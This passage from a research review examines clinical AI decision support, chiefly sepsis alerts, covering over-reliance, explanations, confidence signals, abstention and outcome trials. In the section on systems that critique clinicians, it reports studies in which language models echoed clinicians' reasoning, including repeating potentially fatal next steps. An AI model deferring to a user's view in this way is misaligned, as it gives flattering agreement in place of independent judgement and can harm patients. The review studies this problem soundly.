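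*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
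|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before. But the study was too small to rule out a meaningful loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland.

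The two studies also differed in when they measured doctors' performance without AI. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors go back to working without AI. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although doctors may have improved with practice over that time.

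Learning with AI might even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies. Their study used past records from only six doctors.

These results apply only weakly to sepsis. Finding a polyp is a visual task that a doctor performs continuously for several minutes while software marks the same image. Recognising sepsis means deciding which patients to examine, connecting findings from different sources and noticing changes over hours. Staff who dismiss most sepsis alerts may also be unlikely to become dependent on them. The risk of dependence is probably greater with language models that propose a full diagnosis, because clinicians can leave the reasoning to them as well as the search.

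If nurses start waiting for an alert before they reassess a patient, they may be slower to notice deterioration when the software fails or when they move to a ward without it. Hospitals could check for this by comparing how quickly staff recognise sepsis during planned outages with records from before the system was installed, though they would need many outages to collect enough cases.

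## Ways of presenting suggestions that aim to reduce over-reliance

Designers have tried to reduce over-reliance by changing what clinicians see alongside a suggestion, and when or whether the suggestion appears. A good design helps clinicians reject wrong suggestions without making them reject correct ones. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were right at first kept their diagnosis in 85.6% of cases where the AI was wrong. When the dermatologists were wrong at first and the AI was right, they took its advice in only 10.0% of cases. Making these dermatologists more sceptical would have prevented few errors, and they were already missing most of the benefit of the advice.

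### Explanations

A doctor who can see why a system suggests heart failure can check those reasons against the patient. For the same reason, the FDA requires that clinicians be able to review the basis of some advice.

A trial in *JAMA* in December 2023 tested whether explanations help clinicians spot a faulty AI model. The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot keep blood gases at safe levels. Participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was responsible. They assessed two cases unaided and six with a model's predictions, and in three of those six the predictions came from deliberately biased models. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University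 of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half the participants also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

Participants' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed.

| Predictions shown | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
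| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from biased models by about two points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), a difference that could be due to chance. For the model biased by age, they highlighted low bone density. To spot the fault, a doctor had to notice that bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia and then realise that the model was using it as a sign of old age. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of participants did not know that AI could be biased by patients' characteristics.

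Other tests of visual explanations have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, however, radiologists looking for lung lesions averaged 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Both groups had the same detection rate, so the gain probably came from fewer false alarms. Of the 13 studies of performance that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, five found that explanations helped, six found no effect and two found harm.

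#### Written explanations

Language models can explain a diagnosis in words, which are easier to check than a coloured patch. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

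Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. But the model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75% for the diagnosis alone and 65% for the first item on the list, so some of the benefit may have come from better advice. The benefit over the diagnosis alone was no longer significant at the 5% level after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

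The reasoning averaged 189 words and the bare diagnosis 63. At about 240 words a minute, the reasoning takes half a minute longer to read, which is a short time for a gain of seven points, if the gain is real.

Another experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), measured responses to correct and wrong advice separately. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations improved overall results by making advice more persuasive, which helps only when most of the advice is correct.

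Citations can persuade in the same way. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six doctors answered questions alone, saw CORA's answer, judged whether each citation supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 helpful switches and 23 harmful ones.

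When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who thought no citation supported CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Doctors who thought at least one citation supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The researchers did not assign supporting citations at random, so harder questions may explain some of this gap. Doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may also have been more likely to see support for it.

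Doctors may not use explanations even when they most need them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, put 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulation room with a mannequin, a monitor and an AI display that recommended fluid and drug doses for sepsis. The doctors looked at the AI display more often when its recommendation was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation rather than to the four explanations beside it, though the study was too small to rule out a difference in attention to the explanations. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type did not match how much they looked at it.

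### One recommendation or several options

Some designers expected that less direct advice would make doctors think for themselves. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 American critical-care doctors and six difficult sepsis cases. The doctors chose a combination of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Each doctor saw one of three kinds of advice and handled one case without any. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice beforehand.

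| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | – |

Doctors did significantly better when shown one recommendation than when shown options to avoid, though no format was significantly better than no advice. They over-relied somewhat on the single recommendation, choosing that exact treatment about 19 percentage points more often than unaided doctors, whether it was good or poor. But when it was poor, many chose a neighbouring treatment, for example by accepting the advice on fluids and changing the drugs, and these adjusted plans were often better. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a simple recommendation let doctors focus more on the patient. Some doctors who saw several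 options were frustrated that the options conflicted.

The experiment concerned treatment advice, which a doctor can accept in part. A diagnosis suggestion is harder to accept in part, because a patient either has sepsis or does not.

### Confidence signals and nudges

A confidence signal can help clinicians decide which suggestions to check most carefully, but only if the model is more often right when its confidence is higher. Suppose a system makes 100 suggestions, of which 20 are wrong, and marks the 25 it is least confident about in red. If its confidence is informative, the red group might contain 15 of the errors, and a doctor who checks only that group could catch most of them. If its confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the red group will contain only about five errors. The other 15 will be among the suggestions that the doctor now feels safe to accept, so the signal could be worse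 than none.

A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the suggestions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. But a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every suggestion is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence scores don't help a doctor decide which suggestions to check.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026, tested a confidence signal as part of a nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. Seventy-two doctors with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a confidence rating for each case,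 shown with a red, orange or green light.

According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the researchers set the colours by averaging confidence ratings for the recommendation from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. An average below ChatGPT's usual accuracy gave a red light, a higher average gave orange, and only 100% gave green. A general safety warning stayed on the screen even with a green light.

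Doctors who saw an accuracy reminder and coloured lights rating each suggestion scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A colour takes almost no time to read, so the lights add little work for the clinician, but the hospital has to run three models to rate each suggestion. The trial tested the reminder and the lights together, so it cannot show which one helped.

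The lights may also work less well in ordinary use. The researchers inserted the errors into the recommendations, and a model may detect inserted errors more easily than errors it would have made itself. If all three models are wrong on the same point, a wrong suggestion could get a green light.

Evidence on other confidence displays is mixed. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which showing the system's certainty improved doctors' diagnoses overall but made them worse when the system appeared highly certain. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a test with questions from a law-school entrance exam, in which people were right 47.0% of the time when they saw the model's probabilities and 48.5% when they saw only its answer.

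Epic's sepsis score is not a probability, so a hospital that wanted to show one with its alerts would first have to convert the score using its own patients' records.

### Who gives an opinion first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring. Asking doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the system's suggestion should prevent them from anchoring on it, although they may then defend their own diagnosis when it is wrong.

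*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared the two orders. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to give its own analysis and then produce a table combining it with the doctor's. The table showed whether the doctor or GPT-4 had proposed each diagnosis, with the evidence for and against it. The doctor could discuss any of this with the system before giving a final answer.

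Among the trial's 70 American doctors, those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who saw it after giving their own answers averaged 82%. The second group's answers before seeing the AI's opinion scored 75%, which served as the comparison score for doctors without AI. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), and the trial was designed to detect only a difference of 10 points or more. However, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Jackson and colleagues found one study of order, which also favoured showing the AI's advice first.

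These results do not show which order better prevents over-reliance. The AI alone averaged 87%, well above the unaided doctors, so anchoring on its opinion would usually have helped them. With a less accurate system, the same anchoring could lower their scores. Even with this system, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after doctors saw the AI's second opinion, though they rose in 36%.

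#### Systems that critique the clinician

A critiquing system assesses the doctor's own plan. An early example is ATTENDING, which Perry Miller developed at Yale University in the early 1980s to comment on anaesthetists' plans. Such a system keeps the focus on the doctor's reasoning, but a language model that has seen the doctor's opinion may repeat it instead of assessing it.

Everett and colleagues found signs in a sample of 58 cases that the doctor's diagnoses influenced the AI's. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first and 48% when the doctor went first, even though the AI had instructions to analyse the case independently.

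Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the effect of showing models an expert's reasoning, using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. The reasoning made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to list the correct diagnosis, partly because the expert had already listed it. When the reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 points less likely to list it. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell. On average, the models also repeated 32.1% of the suggested next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal.

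A doctor may take AI advice that matches their own judgement as independent support for it. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study in which pathologists estimated how much of a sample was tumour. When AI advice matched their wrong estimates, it made them hold to those estimates, an effect the researchers called false confirmation.

Lopez and colleagues tested two remedies. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain recovered the lost accuracy in three newer models. Running the model 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the echoing of potentially fatal steps to 5.3%. A simpler safeguard would be to have the model finish and save its analysis before it receives the clinician's.

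Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent about 10 to 12 minutes on each case. Spending that long may be worthwhile for a puzzling diagnosis, but it would not suit routine sepsis alerts. At the University of Michigan, where about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, discussing every flag for ten minutes would take about 80 minutes of staff time for each correct flag.

### Withholding a suggestion

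A system can abstain by withholding a suggestion that is likely to be wrong. It may do so when important readings are missing or too old, when its confidence is low, or when the patient is unlike those in its training data. The last check is needed because a model's confidence can be high even for a kind of patient absent from its training data. Developers can measure how far a patient's values are from those of the nearest training cases, and set a limit so that, say, 99% of patients from the original hospital whose data were kept out of training fall within it.

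Developers choose a confidence cut-off by ranking suggestions for past patients from least to most certain and counting the errors each cut-off would remove. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 suggestions.

| Suggestions withheld | Wrong suggestions shown | Correct suggestions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 0 |
| The 200 least certain | 104 of 800 (13%) | 104 |
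| The 500 least certain | 35 of 500 (7%) | 335 |

The right cut-off depends on how clinicians respond to advice. The doctors in the invented sepsis example above benefited only if at least 65% of suggestions were correct. Here, the 200 least certain suggestions are correct 52% of the time, so those doctors would do better without them. The next 300 are correct 77% of the time, so withholding these too would do more harm than good.

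This calculation assumes that doctors who receive no suggestion behave as they would without the system. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* found that diagnoses would be more accurate if an AI model read chest X-rays first and deferred to doctors when uncertain than if either worked alone. But that result came from combining readings that the doctors and the model had made separately, so the doctors never saw the model abstain.

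Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption with 259 clinicians and cases of acute respiratory failure. Clinicians first treated three patients without AI predictions. For the next six, one group saw all the AI's predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead.

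When the AI was wrong about a condition, clinicians working alone chose the right treatment 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw its prediction. Withholding the prediction closed only part of this gap. Clinicians who saw the message in place of a prediction were also more likely than unaided clinicians to leave a condition untreated, especially if they had not used AI at work before. They seem to have taken the missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although everyone in that group had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

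The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so their system caught every wrong prediction. A real system would miss some and probably provide less protection.

The absence of an alert is even more ambiguous for sepsis. The patient may have a low score, no usable score because the blood count is not back, or a score that the system has withheld. A display that looks the same in all three cases can lead staff to assume that the score is low. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates asking for more information from handing the case to a clinician. The pseudo-code for the NICE rule does the former by prompting a nurse for a missing temperature.

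Language models often fail to abstain when they should. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested models on psychiatric cases, with instructions that allowed them to decline to diagnose. Most models still gave a diagnosis in more than 60% of the cases that experts considered to have too little information. One of the more cautious models also declined nearly 60% of the cases that had enough information.

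### Training

Trials of trained doctors show that training in how AI systems fail does not eliminate over-reliance, although it should make clinicians check suggestions more carefully. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice lowered doctors' scores despite their 20-hour course. In the nudge trial, every doctor had at least 10 hours of training, and those who also saw the accuracy reminder and coloured lights did better. Neither trial included untrained doctors, so they can't show whether the training itself helped.

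Jackson and colleagues found that teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust in it, and that knowing more about AI either had no effect on their decisions or made them worse.

A more specific exercise also failed to help. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports a Japanese study in which ten doctors practised matching their trust in the AI to its reliability in each case. They diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for ten doctors who did not do the exercise, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors judged the AI's reliability correctly in 61.5% of cases. They diagnosed 54.5% of those cases correctly and 20.8% of the rest, though some of that gap may be because both judgements are easier in easy cases.

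## Effects on patients in hospitals that use these systems

A sepsis alert can save a life only if it arrives before staff have recognised the illness, someone acts on it, and the resulting treatment helps. Even an accurate system can fail to meet one of these conditions. At Ochsner Health, for example, most patients who screened positive for sepsis were already receiving appropriate care.

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with sepsis and its system flags 600 of them. Staff are already treating 400 of the 600 and dismiss the alerts for another 80, so 120 patients get treatment sooner. If earlier treatment lowers their risk of death from 20% to 17%, the alerts prevent three or four deaths. If the system's positive predictive value is 13%, as it was at the University of Michigan, it also flags about 4,000 patients who do not have sepsis.

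In this example, mortality among patients with sepsis falls from 20% to about 19.6%. A trial would need several hundred thousand such patients to detect that change reliably. Ordinary shifts in staffing, record-keeping or the mix of patients can change the death rate more than this, so a simple comparison of death rates before and after a hospital installs an alert is weak evidence of the alert's effect.

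### The SCREEN trial

The largest randomised test of a sepsis alert ran in 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 60,055 patients. The alert appeared when a patient had at least two of the three qSOFA signs within 12 hours. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and the bedside nurse and a doctor both had to acknowledge it.

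The trial used a stepped-wedge design. At first the alert ran silently on every ward. The researchers then made it visible on five more wards at a time, in random order and usually at two-month intervals, until all the wards had it.

After statistical adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with screening (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). But the unadjusted death rates were almost identical, at 3.2% with screening and 3.1% without, according to Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, a summary and appraisal of the trial.

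Both results can be right, because in a stepped-wedge trial most of the screened patients arrive later than most of the unscreened ones. Suppose equal numbers of patients arrive in each of two years, and without screening 2.8% would die in the first year and 4.0% in the second. Screening covers 20% of patients in the first year and 80% in the second, and cuts each screened patient's risk of death by 15%. Over both years, the death rate is 3.2% among screened patients and 3.0% among unscreened patients, even though screening saved lives in each year.

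The patients in SCREEN did change in this direction. COVID-19 was present on admission in 11.8% of the screening group and 5.2% of the other group, and 22.7% and 15.8%, respectively, had weakened immune systems. The analysis had to adjust for these differences, so the result depends on how well the statistical model captured changes in risk during the pandemic. If the model overestimated the risk in the later months, it also overestimated the benefit of screening.

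The differences in treatment also look small beside the estimated benefit. Critical Care Reviews reports one death avoided for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 deaths avoided in the screening group. Among patients who triggered an alert, 80.8% of the screening group started new antibiotics during their ward stay, compared with 72.2% of the group whose alerts were silent, a difference of about 370 patients. If the extra antibiotics alone explained the benefit, they would have had to save more than one in three of those patients, which is implausible. Faster treatment of patients who would have received antibiotics anyway could explain part of the benefit, as could closer observation and the extra fluids that doctors ordered.

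Nurses and doctors acknowledged about 12% of the alerts in the unscreened group, probably because some patients moved to wards where alerts were visible. This contamination between the groups would have made the effect look smaller than it was. SCREEN is the strongest evidence that a sepsis alert can reduce deaths, but a true reduction well below 15% would fit the treatment data better. The hospitals had developed the alert within their own record system, so this was not an outside test.

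### Other randomised trials

A system called CONCERN predicts deterioration from how nurses document their care. Like an early warning score, it does not name a condition. Its protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, explains that patterns in nursing records can show that a nurse is watching a patient more closely. CONCERN uses these patterns to pass the nurse's worry on to the rest of the team. The same kind of pattern makes it harder for researchers to test whether a sepsis model adds to what clinicians already know.

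The CONCERN trial randomised 74 hospital units in two American health systems and covered about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The adjusted risk of death was 36% lower (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%), and stays were shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, which could be a drawback of the system or the way it saved lives. The team that developed CONCERN also ran the trial, and other researchers need to confirm an effect this large.

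Two smaller trials measured how quickly patients with sepsis received antibiotics. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes one with 598 emergency patients in a single centre. The record system displayed a sepsis flag and automatically notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Because patients received the flag and the pharmacist's help together, the trial cannot show how much the flag contributed.

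The other trial analysed 574 patients in a Thai hospital. Alerts from a machine-learning model raised the share who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time to antibiotics fell from 50 to 46 minutes, which *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports was not a significant difference. The model had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.73 for qSOFA, but the gain for patients was modest because most already received antibiotics within an hour.

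Early warning scores have shown less benefit in poorer countries. *Vital sign-based Early Warning Scores in low- and middle-income countries* reviews five studies of mortality, none of which found a significant difference. The studies were too few and too varied to combine, so they do not rule out a benefit.

A much larger American trial began recruiting in February 2026 and aims to include 150,000 patients at eight sites, according to a registry entry copied by Syfrah. The trial shows clinicians new risk scores and measures how soon someone takes a patient's vital signs after the score rises. A faster response would show that staff noticed the score, but it would not show that patients fared better.

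### Comparing patients on either side of a threshold

When randomisation is not possible, a regression discontinuity study can be a fairly good substitute. It compares outcomes for patients who score just above the alert threshold with outcomes for those who score just below it. These patients are usually much alike, but only those above the threshold trigger an alert.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this method on four general medical units of an American teaching hospital. The units used Epic's Deterioration Index, with a shared procedure for nurses and doctors to follow after an alert. Among patients with scores near the alert threshold, the alert lowered the share who had a rapid-response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

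The result applies only to patients near the threshold, and the interval is wide. The combined outcome is also hard to interpret because fewer rapid-response calls may mean that patients stayed well after staff acted early, or that staff handled more emergencies without calling the team.

### The Digital Sepsis Alert in England

ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert*, a case study from a publicly funded research partnership, credits a digital alert with a 14% relative reduction in hospital deaths among the patients it flagged and a 35% increase in their chance of getting intravenous antibiotics within an hour. The research paper behind the mortality figure supports a narrower claim.

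Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025), in *Digital innovation in healthcare*, studied four English hospital trusts between 2010 and 2020. They identified patients by diagnosis codes for serious bacterial infection, whether or not an alert had flagged them. At one trust, the odds of death among all these patients fell by 14% (95% confidence interval 5% to 21%). The paper's table of fully adjusted results gives 17% for the same trust.

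The researchers used an interrupted time series, which extends the earlier trend in mortality and compares it with what happened after the change.

| Trust | What it introduced | Adjusted change in odds of death (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Paper sepsis screening tool | −7% (−18% to +5%) |
| B | Digital alert based on observations | −4% (−12% to +5%) |
| C | Digital alert based on observations and blood tests | −17% (−25% to −9%) |
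| D | Electronic record system, with no sepsis tool | +27% (+1% to +60%) |

*Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, shows a significant fall in mortality in only one of the three trusts with sepsis tools, Trust C, after adjusting for earlier trends and differences between patients. The abstract says mortality fell significantly in two of the three, but that count adjusts only for earlier trends.

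Trust C's unadjusted death rate was 5.0% before the alert and 4.8% after it. Most of the estimated benefit depends on assuming that the death rate, which had been rising, would have kept rising without the alert. The researchers checked patients with bleeding in the upper digestive tract, whom a sepsis alert should not affect, and found no significant fall in their death rate. This makes it less likely that a general improvement in hospital care explains the estimated benefit.

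The researchers attribute the apparent 27% increase at Trust D to changes in how staff recorded and coded diagnoses. If record-keeping can produce an effect that large, it could also have produced some of the fall at Trust C. In Trusts A and B, the tools seemed to reduce deaths among older patients only. Trust A's tool was on paper, so software was not necessary for that effect.

An earlier London study by the same group had a stronger comparison, because hospitals turned on the alert in phases and researchers could compare visible alerts with silent ones. The odds of death were about a quarter lower when staff could see the alert. The order of the phases was not random, though, so changes over time could still have affected the result.

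The final report's interviews with 22 staff suggested that alerts were most useful on general wards, where senior doctors are scarcer than in intensive care, and in hospitals with an emergency outreach team available day and night. Some staff entered observations well after taking them, which would delay any alert based on those observations.

### Automatic calls to rapid-response teams

Eleven hospitals in New Jersey began automatically notifying a rapid-response team with critical-care skills when a patient's score on Epic's Deterioration Index passed 60, rather than just showing a warning to the patient's own nurse or doctor. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the institutions' own announcement of the 2026 study, reports that the death rate among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% before the change to 18.6% after it.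 The share of stays with a rapid-response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

The drop in the raw death rate is equivalent to a 24% fall in the odds of death, or 18% after adjusting for patients' risk, so the later patients seem to have been less ill to begin with. If the new system caused all of the adjusted fall, there would be roughly one fewer death for every four extra stays with a rapid-response call, which would be an excellent use of staff time.

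The hospitals trained staff and raised awareness at the same time as they introduced the score, so a before-and-after study cannot isolate the score's effect. The researchers credit the whole programme, not the score alone. The definition of "high-risk" may have introduced another bias. If nurses took vital signs more often after the change, the index would have picked up more brief abnormalities and put more moderately ill patients above 60. The average death rate in the high-risk group would then have fallen even if no patient's chance of survival had improved.

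Epic built the index, and the hospital group that deployed it did the evaluation with Rutgers University. The study provides more evidence about an organised response to deterioration than about diagnosis suggestions.

### The Johns Hopkins TREWS study

The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), a learned sepsis model, monitored 590,736 patients at five American hospitals. A 2022 *Nature Medicine* study of its effects analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

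Every patient in this comparison had an alert, and the groups differed in how clinicians responded to it. A doctor who confirms an alert quickly may have a lighter workload, or a patient whose sepsis is obvious and easier to treat. Either could improve survival even if the alert had no effect. Doctors may also respond fastest to the sickest patients, which could make the alerts look less helpful than they are.

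The researchers used data in the record to adjust for how patients presented and how ill they were. This removes bias only from factors the record captures. For example, suppose the unconfirmed group includes 40 patients whom staff expect to die and have decided not to treat aggressively, and the risk of death is 15% for everyone else in both groups. If all 40 die, adding them to 1,000 others raises the unconfirmed group's death rate to 18.3%, a difference of 3.3 points even if prompt confirmation has no benefit.

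The study supports the idea that responding promptly to a correct alert helps, but it does not show that installing TREWS lowered mortality at the five hospitals. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* describes the result as an 18% lower chance of death when clinicians acted on the alerts, which readers could easily mistake for the effect of the software. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed TREWS and produced the study, and Bayesian Health sells the system's successor.

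Pooling studies does not fix weak comparisons. AONL's *Sepsis alert systems in EDs tied to improved outcomes, study finds* describes a meta-analysis of 22 emergency-department studies with 19,580 patients, in which alert systems were associated with 19% fewer deaths. If mortality was falling for other reasons in many of those studies, the average will include that fall.

### Language models that check clinicians' records

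Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, uses software called AI Consult, in which a language model compares a clinician's notes and decisions with good practice, including local guidelines. The software runs during the visit and uses visit records, not data from patient monitors. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red for problems that the clinician should review before continuing.

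In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda Health and OpenAI, which made the underlying model, compared clinicians with and without the software across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the software. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

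The reviewers judged the written record, so a prompt that made a clinician write fuller notes could have counted as an improvement in care. Most patients at a primary-care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so better decisions can make little difference to how patients feel. Both developers of the system helped produce the results.

A cluster-randomised trial of hospital sepsis care also found that recorded care improved more clearly than patient outcomes. A language model checked whether treatment met the SEP-1 quality standard, and staff received rapid feedback. Compliance rose by 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 23.4), but admissions to intensive care and deaths within 30 days did not change significantly. The largest improvement was in completing the recommended volume of fluid, a measure that depends heavily on what staff write down. The trial had only about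 300 patients, so it could easily have missed an effect on deaths.

### Unnecessary treatment and other harms

SCREEN measured harm the most carefully because it counted outcomes in all patients, including those without sepsis. The last column below applies the trial's adjusted ratios to the rates in the unscreened group.

| Outcome | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) | Approximate change per 10,000 patients screened |
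|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) | 47 fewer |
| Treatment with vasopressors | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) | 39 fewer |
| New multidrug-resistant organism | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) | 23 fewer |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) | 14 more |
| Emergency call for resuscitation | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) | 15 more |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) | 69 more |

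The increase in *C. difficile*, a gut infection linked to antibiotics, fits the rise in antibiotic treatment among flagged patients, but the fall in resistant organisms does not. Average antibiotic-free days were nearly the same, at 83.8 out of 90 with screening and 83.9 without. Those averages include all patients, most of whom never triggered an alert, so extra antibiotic use among those who did could have little effect on them.

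The increase in kidney treatment is harder to explain. Some patients saved by screening may have lived long enough to need dialysis, but the estimated increase is larger than the fall in deaths. Some antibiotics can damage the kidneys, as can severe COVID-19, which was more common in the screening group. If the model did not fully adjust for COVID-19, its estimates may overstate this harm and understate the survival benefit.

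Sepsis alerts may rarely lead to long courses of unnecessary antibiotics where doctors review each patient carefully. At two affiliated hospitals in Los Angeles in 2019, doctors started or broadened antibiotics in 131 of 576 cases with a positive sepsis screen. In 17 of the 576 cases (3%), they continued antibiotics for more than three days without an apparent infection. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of those courses the screen caused.

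Alerts can also use staff time without helping patients. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, reports that automated alerts based on the NEWS early warning score did not reduce intensive-care transfers or deaths at its hospitals and caused alarm fatigue. The replacement system recalculates a patient's risk every 20 minutes, but after paging staff about a patient, it does not page them about that patient again for six hours.

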